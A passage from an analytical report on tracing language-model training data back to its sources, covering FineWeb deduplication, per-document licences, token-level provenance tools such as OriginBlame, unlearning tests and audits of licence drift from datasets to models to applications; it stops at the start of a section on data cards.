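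Published code does not always show what happened to a particular document. Hugging Face explained to a user that in some FineWeb crawls, the mapping between files broke partway through deduplication. The program removed the correct number of documents from each crawl, but not the duplicates it had identified. The user had noticed that the corrected crawls were larger than the faulty ones. Texts in the biggest clusters of duplicates tend to be short, so removing the right documents deleted less text.

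An auditor who checked only the totals for those crawls would have found nothing wrong, but a list of removed documents would have exposed the error. Because of the error, a claim about FineWeb also has to specify the version, or a reader could search the wrong set of documents. *L20-Edu-135M*, the small model from the auditable study, was trained partly on FineWeb's educational subset. Its paper identifies the source datasets by their public names and refers readers to the model card and a data manifest for the exact revisions.

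FineWeb2 comes closer to providing a removal log. Its developers deduplicated the text before applying the quality filters, and they released versions from before and after filtering. If the publisher's page is in the first version but not the second, the filtering stage must have removed it. The comparison does not show which rule removed the page, and it does not cover pages already removed as duplicates.

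### Corpora with a licence for each document

The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* sets out a minimum record for each document in a training corpus: its author or owner, its actual licence and a link to the original. It adds that most machine learning projects record no licence for individual documents. The Common Pile is an exception, as its metadata includes a licence entry for each of the about 6.9 million documents in its main web subset.

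Each page's licence entry rests partly on a judgement about the whole site. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 crawls for pages with a Creative Commons marker. On some pages the marker applied only to a photograph, so the team manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where all the content had a Creative Commons licence. The description of the subset mentions a further review by an AI system and a second human team, but has the placeholder "todo" instead of the number of domains they removed.

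Other parts of the Common Pile work in a similar way. The team chose about 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed more than 1.1 million of their videos. GitHub comments take the licence of the software project they belong to. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* credits the curators with reviewing the licences of individual works, which overstates what they did for these sources. A licence entry on each document is still valuable because, if the team later found that a site had the wrong licence, it could remove that site's pages and leave the rest.

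The entry also matters because the licence notice may have been removed from the text. Before training their own models, Kandpal and colleagues removed repetitive text, including licence statements, from several sources. For those documents, the metadata is the corpus's only record of the licence. They collected the data in late 2024 and warn that owners may have changed their terms since then, so an auditor should read the recorded licence as the terms at that time.

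Common Corpus is similar in size, covers more languages and accepts many of the same licences. But Kandpal and colleagues found that it does not keep full licence information for each document across all its sources, and Open Future says it relies on declarations for whole collections. An auditor who doubted a declaration might have to check the original source of every document it covers.

Code is easier to document because programmers already store it with its revision history. The Stack v2, a large collection of source code, records each file's repository, path, revision and detected licences. The Common Pile relied on this detection to select openly licensed code. If the detection is wrong, an auditor can still use the repository and revision to look up the licence file that accompanied the code.

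### What the tokenizing tools write

These fields are attached to documents, but models are trained on packed tokens. Xue tested what happens to metadata in this conversion by running Chinese Wikipedia pages through an ordinary Datatrove pipeline. Datatrove keeps a metadata field with each document until it reaches the tokenizer. The packed output contained document boundaries but no author information. According to Xue, the preprocessing script in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training library, discards metadata in the same way.

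Document boundaries are still useful for tracing tokens to their source. If the developer also keeps the input files and the order in which the tokenizer processed them, the 5,000th stretch of tokens belongs to the 5,000th document, whose address is in the input file. Without the order, an auditor can decode the tokens and search the original corpus for the text. In FineWeb, that search might return 20 captures of the same article, with no way to tell which one was in the packed file.

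The Allen Institute's Dolma toolkit, a standard tool the institute built for its own models, keeps token-level provenance. Alongside each file of tokens, its tokenizer writes a table with each document's start and end positions, its identifier, and the file and line it came from.

For the first OLMo models, the institute also published the order in which the training software read the sequences. To see what was in the 1,000th batch, a reader can look up its sequences in the order file, find their positions in the token files, and use the table to identify the documents at those positions. The identifiers then lead to the web addresses. Few other models come with the records needed to trace a batch back to its sources in this way.

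With Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI, a reader can also reconstruct the batch of text used at any training step. But Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, has no web addresses for its pages from Common Crawl, so the reader often can't tell where the text came from.

Kandpal and colleagues released the filtered training data for their two Comma models, along with the mixing weights and intermediate versions of the models. These show what text the models could have been trained on and roughly how often. To identify the 512 sequences in a given step of the smaller training run, a reader would also need the order in which the sequences were used.

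### Using a saved address to correct a corpus

If a corpus keeps each document's web address, developers can apply a site's later decisions to pages already crawled. The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre that released the Apertus models in 2025 did this using robots.txt, a file in which many websites list the parts of the site that crawlers may visit. The team applied the rules that sites had in early 2025 to older crawls as well. If a site had since blocked AI crawlers, the team removed its pages even from crawls made years before the block. Common Crawl had collected those pages under the earlier rules, and the team could identify which ones to remove only because each document still had its address.

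Hugging Face likewise removed specific domains from FineWeb in a January 2025 update. This method is simple and takes little computation, since a program only has to compare each web address with a list.

But if our publisher blocks crawlers and deduplication kept the aggregator's copy, nothing in the corpus matches the publisher's domain and the article stays. TxT360's count would show that other copies had existed, but the developer would have no reason to look at that document. If a corpus kept cluster numbers and every copy's address, the developer could search for the publisher's address, find the cluster and decide what to do with the remaining copies.

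## Experiments that carry provenance through to the tokens

A developer who has kept every document's web address can remove one site's pages from a corpus. The address is less useful when a removal request comes from a person who contributed to hundreds of pages on someone else's site, or when the developer has only the packed training files. Xue built OriginBlame, which came out in July 2026, for both situations. It carries the names of known authors from the source pages to the packed tokens.

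### How OriginBlame links authors to tokens

OriginBlame keeps three layers of records in plain text files beside the data. The authors layer records each person's name and email address, and whether they have withdrawn consent. The sections layer gives the path, authors, licence and year of each source. The document index records which sections each line of the training data (usually one document) came from.

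Hashes connect the layers. An author's identifier is a hash of their name and email address, a section's is a hash of its path, licence and year, and a line's is a hash of its content. To find out who wrote line 500 of a file, the program hashes the line, looks up the result in the document index and follows the identifiers to the section and its authors. It can also find all of an author's lines. When an author withdraws, the program changes only the flag in that author's entry, and later searches treat all the linked lines as withdrawn.

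The section hash does not cover the text of the source. If someone edits a page but its path, licence and year stay the same, both versions have the same identifier. To find out which version the developer used, an auditor would need another record, such as a saved copy of the page.

OriginBlame finds documents in a packed file by adding up the token counts in a separate token index. Each index entry also records the document's sections, the name of the tokenizer and a withdrawal flag. If several processes tokenize documents in parallel, the program merges their entries before it calculates any positions, because the running totals depend on the final order. For the same reason, it never deletes an entry. A developer who changes the data has to rebuild the index.

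### What the tracking cost

Xue tested the program on Chinese Wikipedia, where each page's history lists its contributors. The largest test covered 219,555 pages, 482,543 contributors and 712 million tokens. Every line of data had a complete chain back to its source and authors, and a search for one author's tokens took 69 milliseconds.

The slowdown depended on the software and the data. Tracking reduced throughput by 1.3% to 4.0% in Hugging Face's Datasets library and by 2.1% to 19.0% in Datatrove. On Linux kernel source code, the loss in Datatrove reached 41.2%, because small code files are quick to process and record-keeping takes up more of the time. That figure comes from a test with 10,000 files, and Xue gives no Datatrove result for the full set of 44,222. The records made the stored Wikipedia data 1.23 to 1.33 times larger.

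Changing a single character in a line changes its hash and breaks the link to its source. OriginBlame's repair function first looks for lines with unchanged hashes. It then compares the embeddings of the remaining lines with those of the old lines, and gives each line the source of an old one that is similar enough. To test it, Xue altered about 10% of the lines, deleted 5% and inserted 5% new ones. The function found a source for 96% to 98% of the resulting lines.

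That rate does not measure accuracy. In the test with 100,000 lines, 84,821 had unchanged hashes, and embeddings matched another 13,222. Since Xue had altered only about 10,000 lines, roughly 3,000 or more of the embedding matches must have been inserted lines, which were garbled copies of existing ones. Crediting the original's source may be reasonable for those, but Xue does not report how many matches led to the right page. The method could credit the wrong publisher on news sites, where many articles describe the same event.

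### Deleting one contributor's work

Xue took 10,000 Wikipedia pages and asked how much a developer would delete unnecessarily by discarding the whole dataset whenever one contributor withdrew. Without record-level provenance, over-deletion was 101× for one contributor and 1.3× for another. The abstract's statement that provenance eliminates over-deletion "from 101× to 1.3×" can be misread as a comparison of results before and after tracking.

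| Contributor | Lines linked to the contributor | Whole dataset compared with those lines |
|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7,953 | 1.3 times as many |
| Walter Grassroot | 1,712 | 5.8 times as many |
| KLBot2 | 499 | 20 times as many |
| HuangQQ | 99 | 101 times as many |

Each line came from a single page, so a list of the contributors to each source file would have identified the same lines as OriginBlame, as Xue acknowledges.

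All four contributors worked only on pages with several authors, so the lines linked to them also contain other people's writing. Removing HuangQQ's 99 lines, for example, also removes everything anyone else wrote on those pages. OriginBlame gives someone who contributed one sentence the same power to withdraw a record as someone who wrote nearly all of it. InternetArchiveBot is an automated account, so it would be odd to treat its edits as a claim to four fifths of the dataset.

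The Linux kernel is a better test of fine-grained records because its version history shows who last changed each line of code. In the 1,000 files with the most changes, deleting whole files to remove Linus Torvalds's contributions would have removed about nine times as many lines as necessary, compared with 1.3 times as many in the full set. These figures are not directly comparable because Xue traced authorship line by line only in those 1,000 files and used counts of each author's changes for the rest.

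### Removing the data's effect on a model

Deleting text from the training files has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. Machine unlearning methods try to reduce the influence of chosen data on a finished model, but the developer must specify that data, known as the forget set. Xue tested whether provenance records produce a better forget set than random selection does.

The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on questions and answers that another model had written from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. For each of three contributors, Xue compared the records linked to that person, all records from pages they had worked on, and a random selection the same size as the first set. The table shows the results for NPO, one of two unlearning methods. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it should rise for the text to be forgotten (the forget set) and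 stay low for everything else. The last column gives the share of answers in the forget set that the model could still reconstruct from part of the prompt.

| Contributor | Forget set | Perplexity, text to forget | Perplexity, other text | Answers reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | None | 4.5 | 5.0 | 76% |
| InternetArchiveBot | Linked records | 8.3 | 7.0 | 50% |
| | Whole pages | 8.3 | 7.5 | 64% |
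| | Random | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5% |
| Fozuxilai | Linked records | 7.3 | 6.3 | 88% |
| | Whole pages | 7.8 | 5.9 | 92% |
| | Random | 8.2 | 7.5 | 45% |
| Ohtashinichiro | Linked records | 7.3 | 6.5 | 79% |
| | Whole pages | 7.2 | 5.5 | 96% |
| | Random | 8.3 | 7.4 | 15% |

Unlearning the linked records did less damage to the model's predictions of other text than unlearning random ones, by 7% to 16%. Unlearning whole pages did even less damage for two of the three contributors, so the finest records did not always give the best result. For those same two contributors, unlearning the random sets also raised perplexity more on the text to be forgotten, so some of the linked records' advantage may come from weaker unlearning.

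The results in the last column are worse for anyone who wants their work removed. After unlearning, the model could still reconstruct at least half of the answers in every set based on provenance, and for two contributors the share was above the 76% measured before unlearning.

A score based on the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones also did not consistently favour linked records over random ones. The second method, RMU, caused little forgetting with any set, and the random sets did slightly less damage to other text. Xue reports that provenance won five of six comparisons and tied one, but this counts only the NPO results. Xue also ran each test only once and measured the damage on a different set of remaining records each time. The results are weak evidence that provenance makes unlearning less harmful, and no evidence that it makes a model forget a contributor's work.

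Even a perfect forget set may not be enough to unlearn the data in it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers methods that receive only the trained model and the data to forget. Two different datasets can produce the same model, but retraining on each without the forget set could produce very different models. Such a method receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot give the right result for both.

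Replaying the training avoids this problem but takes more computing. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) fixes the position of every training row and the random seeds. To remove rows, it builds a new token file with dummy sequences in their place and runs the training again with the same settings. In a check on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched every parameter exactly, both with no deletions and with a random 5% of the data removed. The developer has to set this up before training and must know exactly which rows to remove. A provenance index would help identify them.

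Keeping data in case someone later asks for its deletion creates a privacy risk. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes saving other information during training, so that a developer can delete a person's data immediately and still make the model unlearn it. OriginBlame's records remain usable after a developer deletes the raw files, but the records include names and email addresses. Xue suggests replacing these with hashes and keeping an encrypted list of identities elsewhere.

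### Records that survive filtering and deduplication

The pipelines Xue tested had no deduplication stage. Ettinger and colleagues write that Olmo 3's deduplication stage chose arbitrarily which exact copy of a text to keep. If a developer added OriginBlame after that stage, it would record only the page whose copy was kept.

Adding it earlier would help only if the deduplication program passed on the sources of all the copies. The document index can hold them because each entry can list several sections, but it does not record how they combine. The newspaper article with three copies (p + a + b) and a summary based on all three pages (p · a · b) would have the same list. If any listed author withdrew, OriginBlame would mark the whole record as withdrawn, so the blogger who copied the article could have it removed from the corpus.

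OriginBlame also records only a single link, from the original source to the final output. It does not show which filters a document passed or which paragraphs a program cut from it, and a rejected document has no entry.

Older systems for tabular data keep more of this information. In *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance*, Chapman, Missier and colleagues compare a table before and after each step and infer where each value came from. This works even when the code for the step is hidden. The record marks every removed value with the step that removed it, but it would not identify the remaining copy of a deleted duplicate. When the program cannot determine which inputs produced a new value, it treats all of them as sources.

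Recording every value takes a lot of space. A census table with 32,561 rows produced 3.9 million provenance entries and 9.7 million links between them, totaling 1.04 gigabytes. Capturing them took 28 seconds.

Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, reduced the memory needed by recording only which input row led to which output row at each step. They trace individual values later from a short description of the columns. An input row with no corresponding output row is one that a filter removed, so the record also serves as a removal log. On the census data, the record took up 10.44 megabytes of memory, or about 320 bytes per row, compared with 4,012 megabytes for the method that Chapman and colleagues used. At the same rate, the 252.6 billion web documents that entered the Olmo 3 pipeline would need about 80 terabytes,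 which would fit on disk but not in the memory of an ordinary computer. The system keeps its records in memory because it is meant to help developers find mistakes while they are still building a pipeline.

Row and column records can also guide deletion. *Messy Code Makes Managing ML Pipelines Difficult?* (2024) gives an example in which customers' credit card numbers have leaked into email subject lines. The system traces the subject lines to the affected cells of the training table, blanks those cells, then sets the corresponding numbers in the model's input to zero.

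*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool that prepares data for the later stages of language model training. Each sample carries a list of the steps it has passed through, with the time, the software version and a hash of the settings for each, and no step may alter an earlier entry. A step that rejects a sample must record a reason, such as a failed check for false statements and its score, and the tool saves the rejected sample in a separate file. The tool's developers treat any unexplained removal as a bug. If the tool rejected our publisher's article, the developer could look up which step rejected it and why.

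Most processing software tracks the dataset as a whole. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025) describes a system for very large datasets that reports how overall statistics change after each step. A developer can use these statistics to notice that a filter is too strict, but not to find out what happened to a particular page.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, extend the records into training. Their system logs whether each sample was used for training or testing, estimates how much it contributed to particular predictions, and protects the logs against later changes. They tested it on a neural network of a type used for images and on a model that combines several kinds of medical data. Training either one is a far smaller task than training a language model. Estimating the contributions takes most of the computation, which grows with the number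 of training samples multiplied by the number of parameters.

### Tracing tokens in much larger corpora

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, about 21,000 times as many as Xue's largest test. At two bytes per token and the same ratio of records to data, OriginBlame's files would take up about 7 terabytes, though web pages tend to be shorter than these Wikipedia entries and would need more records per token. Storage would probably be a smaller obstacle than two limitations of the program itself. A developer cannot add OriginBlame's provenance to an existing dataset, and the program does not yet have a parser for Common Crawl's archives.

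Two projects from late 2026 trace tokens in much larger corpora by giving up author records and starting from data that other groups had already filtered. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 400 billion tokens. Their software shuffles the documents with random number generators started from a published seed, then packs them into sequences. Anyone with the seed and the lists of input files can rebuild the exact contents of any sequence without a stored index of positions.

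The rebuilt sequence shows which documents the model was trained on, but not whether another document contained the same article. The training data includes both DCLM-baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-copies that appear in both. Although no document record repeats during the run, the model could have been trained on two copies of our publisher's article.

In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) used 6.35 trillion tokens, about 9,000 times as many as Xue used. The data was Dolma 3 Mix, which the Allen Institute released with Olmo 3 as its training data. They published an index of the document boundaries in the packed files. Each packed file comes from one input file, so a file name and a row number identify a document. A reader can list the documents in any training step and get the exact version of the corpus. To check the index, they traced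 170 sequences back to their source documents and tokenized those documents again, and the tokens matched exactly.

Their corpus still differs from the one used for Olmo 3. Dolma 3 Mix marks repeated passages for removal in 14.3% of its documents but does not specify how to remove them, so Oba and colleagues left them in. To tell which passages from those documents a model was trained on, an auditor needs to know whether its developer removed the marked passages, as well as the corpus version and row number.

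## Audits of dataset and model licences

Developers who reuse a dataset often rely on the licence label on the website that hosts it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and legal experts, compared the labels on three websites with the licences that the creators of 1,858 text datasets had chosen (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). The datasets came from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, so the audit does not cover web corpora such as FineWeb.

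For each dataset, the team gathered licence statements from GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code (a catalogue of research papers, code and datasets) and the original paper. An annotator then checked whether the creators had licensed the data itself, not just the accompanying code. The team sorted the datasets into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial use only, academic use only, and no licence specified. If a dataset had several licences, the team classified it by the strictest one.

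*A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, the version published in 2024, reports omission rates of more than 70% and error rates of more than 50%. An omission means the website showed no licence, and an error means the website's label put the dataset in a different category from the team's label. The 2023 paper has the results for each site.

| Website | No licence shown | Category differed from the team's | Label too permissive |
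|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 16% |

These rates overlap. On Hugging Face, the categories differed for 1,203 datasets, but for 894 of these the site showed no licence where the team had found one. For another 395 datasets, the team found no licence either, so the blank label counts as an omission even though it was accurate. The last column also includes blank labels on datasets with restricted use.

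A label that allows commercial use is more likely to mislead a developer than a blank one. In the sample, 462 Hugging Face labels allowed commercial use. The team confirmed 176 of them, found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and found that the creators had restricted use of the data in the other 122. People who upload datasets often seem to mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

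Some of the 122 may be debatable. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues treated those terms as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that the terms may not bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person made with OpenAI's models.

The manual search found many of the missing licences, reducing the share of datasets with no known licence from about 70% on the websites to 31%. The team also checked about 500 papers by hand to find where the datasets' text came from. For 7% of the datasets, the creators had used web pages without saying which ones.

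The team later extended the project beyond these datasets. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the web sources that supply training data. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) added speech and video, and cites individual datasets dating back to a 1990 collection of speech recordings.

### Licence terms on the way from dataset to application

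Even if a dataset has the correct licence label, its terms can disappear when someone trains a model on it or builds that model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this licence drift using information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They linked datasets to models through the tags on each model's page. To find applications, they searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then used a program to check that the code loads the model and does not just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 GitHub projects.

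The researchers sorted the licences into categories and counted how often the category stayed the same from one stage to the next. Permissive licences, such as MIT, allow almost any use as long as the user gives credit. Share-alike licences require adaptations to carry the same or compatible terms.

| Licence category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
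| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |

The category definitions explain a little of the loss. Licences that are both non-commercial and share-alike have their own category, so a model released under those stricter terms counts as having dropped the plain non-commercial terms.

Permissive licences make up 91.1% of all application licences in these chains, and 91.9% among applications that use a permissive model. The second figure is about what we would expect if developers licensed their own code the same way whatever model they used, so these high shares are not evidence that developers take model licences into account.

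Changing a licence label does not always breach the original terms, so Jewitt and colleagues estimated how many changes do by writing rules that compare what two licences require and forbid. The rules flagged 128,568 of the 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%). In 109,214 of these, the model had a machine learning licence and the application had a permissive one. Machine learning licences, such as OpenRAIL, forbid particular uses and commonly require applications to include the licence terms.

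The 35.5% rate depends heavily on the choice of rules. The rate was 3.2% under the rules in the European Union's licensing tool and 1.1% under the rules from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules miss the special terms of machine learning licences. This is plausible, because all the other conflicts they flagged affect only 5.3% of the links.

But their search found programs that load a model by name. Such a program can download the model from Hugging Face when it runs, so the GitHub project may not contain a copy. Whether its developer still has to pass on the model's terms depends on the licence's wording, and some of the flagged projects may have broken no rule.

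The rules matter less for datasets and models, where Jewitt and colleagues flagged 17.5% of the links, compared with 12.1% under the European rules. However, the law is less clear, because many licences set conditions for derivative or adapted works, and Mahari and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether a trained model is a derivative of its data. If it is not, a developer may be free to train a model on share-alike data and release it under MIT terms. The change of licence still matters to an auditor because a developer who sees only the model's label won't learn that the data had conditions.

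In July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues published a study of 232,270 complete chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. They found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Among the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one category of terms along the way. Share-alike terms applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains and reached the application in only 739.

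These percentages give extra weight to popular items. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets, and 1,656 applications use the model. Each pairing of a dataset with an application counts as a separate chain, so this model alone could account for nearly 35,000 chains, or 15% of the total. It is labelled Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, although nine of its 21 datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The study therefore measures how often a licensing problem reaches an application, not how many datasets have one.

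The problems are also concentrated in a few datasets. Some models have a clear licence even though their training dataset has none, and the top tenth of these unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of such cases. One of them, ImageNet-1K, is an image collection used to train computer vision models, and it reaches 1,709 applications. A hosting site could therefore improve many chains by investigating a small number of datasets.

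### Permissive labels without the licence text

The permissive MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD 3-Clause licences require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether the licence texts and copyright notices were there to pass on.

They began with 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and selected the 28,724 in which all three items had one of these licences. They then searched each item's files for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

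| What the files contained | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Number of items checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. The team searched only files with likely names, such as "license" or "readme", but overlooked files cannot explain figures this high. When the team scanned every file in a sample of 345 datasets, they found only five whose licences the narrower search had completely missed.

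A more likely explanation is that the two websites encourage different habits. Programmers on GitHub usually add a separate licence file to a project. On Hugging Face, most people who upload a dataset or model state the licence only in the header of its description page.

The legal effect of the missing text is less clear. The licence conditions apply to people who copy the work, so an owner who uploads a dataset with only an MIT label has not broken their own licence. The label may also be good evidence that the owner meant to allow reuse. Jewitt and colleagues call the permission ambiguous because the text that grants the rights and sets the conditions is missing. In practice, later users have no notice to pass on, and an auditor may not be able to tell who gave permission.

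The team also checked whether models kept the copyright notices of the datasets they were trained on, using the 23 datasets that had both documents. Those datasets had 58 links to models, and 16 of the links (27.59%) kept the same notice. The two decimal places suggest more precision than such a small sample allows.

If the 58 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40%. The real uncertainty is greater because several links can start from the same dataset, and one developer who always or never copies notices could noticeably change the result. The test also required an exact match apart from capitalisation and punctuation, so it would miss a rephrased notice. We can reasonably conclude that many models drop the notice, but not that about 28% of models in general keep it.

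Of 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice, although an application that downloads the model when it runs might not need to include the notice. In the few chains where both the dataset and the model had complete documents, 12 of the 27 applications at the end kept both notices. This shows that applications can keep both, although the sample is small.

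### Tracing a dataset's components with an AI agent

Mahari and colleagues needed many volunteers to trace 1,858 datasets. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) automated the work with AutoCompliance, an AI agent they developed at LG AI Research.

The agent starts from a dataset's web page, looks for the licence terms and lists everything the creators used to build the dataset, including other datasets, websites, AI models and software. It then repeats the search for each of those components, and for their components, until it finds no more. The longest chain it found had 16 steps.

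The agent scores the legal risk of each component on up to 14 criteria, such as whether the licence allows changes to the data. Scores run from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). For the dataset as a whole, it takes the worst score on each criterion from the dataset and all its components, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

overall score = Σ (weight of criterion × lowest score on that criterion)

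UltraFeedback, a text dataset labelled with an MIT licence, is low-risk and commercially usable when judged only by its own terms. After tracing its components, the system put it in the highest risk class because its creators had used Common Crawl and OpenAI's GPT-4. Across the whole study, 2,852 datasets looked safe for commercial use by their own terms, but only 605 (21%) still did after tracing.

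The 21% is an estimate of how many datasets a cautious company would accept, and the other 2,247 are not necessarily illegal to use. Under the lowest-score rule, one risky component determines a dataset's result, just as always choosing the strictest label would block an essay that its author had also released under CC BY. The system also rates web crawls as high-risk, though courts are still deciding when developers may train on web pages.

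Kim and colleagues compared the agent with lawyers on 216 of the 1,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face. Five trained legal experts first agreed on the correct components and licence terms. The researchers then divided the datasets among five lawyers with at least 20 hours of training in similar tasks. They also tested the September 2024 versions of two general AI products.

| Who did the tracing | Score for components | Score for licence terms |
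|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.0% | 95.8% |
| Lawyers | 64.2% | 87.7% |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.2% | 22.2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.0% | 39.8% |

The agent took 53 seconds per dataset and cost $0.29, while the lawyers took about 40 minutes and cost $207.

Each score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of different items across the answer and the reference list, so both missed components and wrong additions lower it. A lawyer who lists all three components of a dataset plus one that does not belong scores 75% despite missing nothing. Kim and colleagues describe the lawyers as overlooking more than 35% of the components, which the score does not measure. The agent scored higher overall, but the scores do not show how many components it or the lawyers missed.

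Automation also cannot recover terms that nobody published. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 datasets, websites, models and tools in the study. A manual check showed that most of the others had no licence information available online. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public database of results, adds that lawyers check the agent's findings and that the company cannot guarantee their accuracy.

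### Undeclared training data and other people's texts

The studies of licence drift can follow a dataset into a model only if the model's developer names the dataset. In the February 2026 audit, developers named datasets for only 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%), and they may have left some out. The audits also can't trace the training data of most proprietary models because their developers do not disclose it.

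The models people actually use can be linked to a dataset more often than the 7.1% figure suggests. More than nine in ten models on the site had no likes, and many of those may be tests or abandoned uploads. The team kept the models with at least one like, added the models those were built on, and linked 26% of this group to a dataset. An outside auditor would still have no starting point for about three quarters of the group.

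A defender of the audits could reply that these limits probably make them undercount gaps rather than overcount them. Developers who name their datasets may be more careful than those who don't, and popular models get more scrutiny, so licence records for other models could be even worse.

There is little direct evidence for this. Jewitt and colleagues say the direction of the bias is unclear, and none of these studies checked a sample of models with undeclared training data. One comparison points the other way. In the permissive chains, 3.0% of all datasets and models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 1.5% (7 of 462) of those from the 15 most-followed verified organizations, which include Google, Microsoft and Meta. If well-known publishers are no more careful than others, there is less reason to assume that obscure ones are worse.

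The reply is also weak when the claim is that developers broke a licence. Counting every changed label as a breach would exaggerate the problem. The share of model-to-application links in conflict also ranges from 1.1% to 35.5%, depending on which rules are applied.

A dataset with undisclosed sources can look safer than one with good documentation. Kim and colleagues' agent found no components for 1,526 of the 3,612 datasets they started with, so it rated each of these only on the dataset's own licence terms. Some of them probably had sources that their creators had not described. If UltraFeedback's documentation had listed none of its sources, the dataset would have kept its low-risk rating.

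Rights records for the texts inside a dataset can have gaps too. *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on machine learning datasets, points out that benchmark datasets often combine sources with different copyright holders and permissions. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The creators could license the questions, but other people had written the paragraphs.

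Matching labels can therefore hide a missing permission. Someone could copy our publisher's article into a dataset and give the dataset an MIT label. If the model and the application also had MIT labels, the drift studies would count the terms as intact, even though the publisher had never agreed to them.

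## Data cards and the training data summaries required by law

A licence label gives a single fact about a dataset. Researchers have designed longer documents in which a dataset's creators explain where its contents came from and how they processed them. California and the European Union now also require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. These documents describe data at most at the level of whole datasets. Our publisher might learn from one that a developer used Common Crawl, but not whether the publisher's article was in the training data.

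### Datasheets and Data Cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that datasets should have one too. Their questions cover the life of a dataset, from the reasons for creating it through collection and cleaning to distribution and maintenance.

The main provenance question is "How was the data associated with each instance acquired?", where an instance is a single item such as a document. The dataset's creators also state whether they kept the raw data and whether their processing software is available. An auditor would need the raw data and the software to rerun the pipeline.

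One of the rights questions is whether any third parties have imposed intellectual property restrictions on the data. This is separate from the question about the dataset's overall licence, so a careful answer for SQuAD would show that its creators could license their questions but not the Wikipedia paragraphs.

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them across the other groups. After advice from lawyers, the researchers also replaced compliance questions with factual ones.

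"Datasheets for Datasets" says that a datasheet's main purpose for dataset creators is to make them think about what they are doing, which is why the paper calls for people to write datasheets by hand. Datasheets were not designed for audits. The paper says they are not meant for tracking provenance or versions, or as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a more compact format developed at Google. The template covers 31 themes, including the data's upstream sources, the filtering criteria, and compliance matters such as licensing. For each theme, the dataset's creators answer questions at three levels of detail. For the sources of a web corpus, the questions might be whether it contains crawled pages, which crawls they came from, and why the team chose those crawls. The third kind is the hardest to answer because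 teams often don't write down their reasons.

Programs cannot reliably extract a licence from the prose in data cards and training data summaries. Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets, puts facts such as the licence, the creator and the address of each file in labelled fields. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in an AI system. With records like these, a company could quickly find every product that depends on a withdrawn dataset.

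If the record includes file hashes, an auditor can also confirm that it describes the copy they have. A matching hash does not show that the licence field is correct, and many of the wrong licence labels on Hugging Face were machine-readable too. A single licence field also has no room for complications, whereas in prose the SQuAD creators could explain which parts of the dataset they had the right to license.

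### How teams fill in the cards

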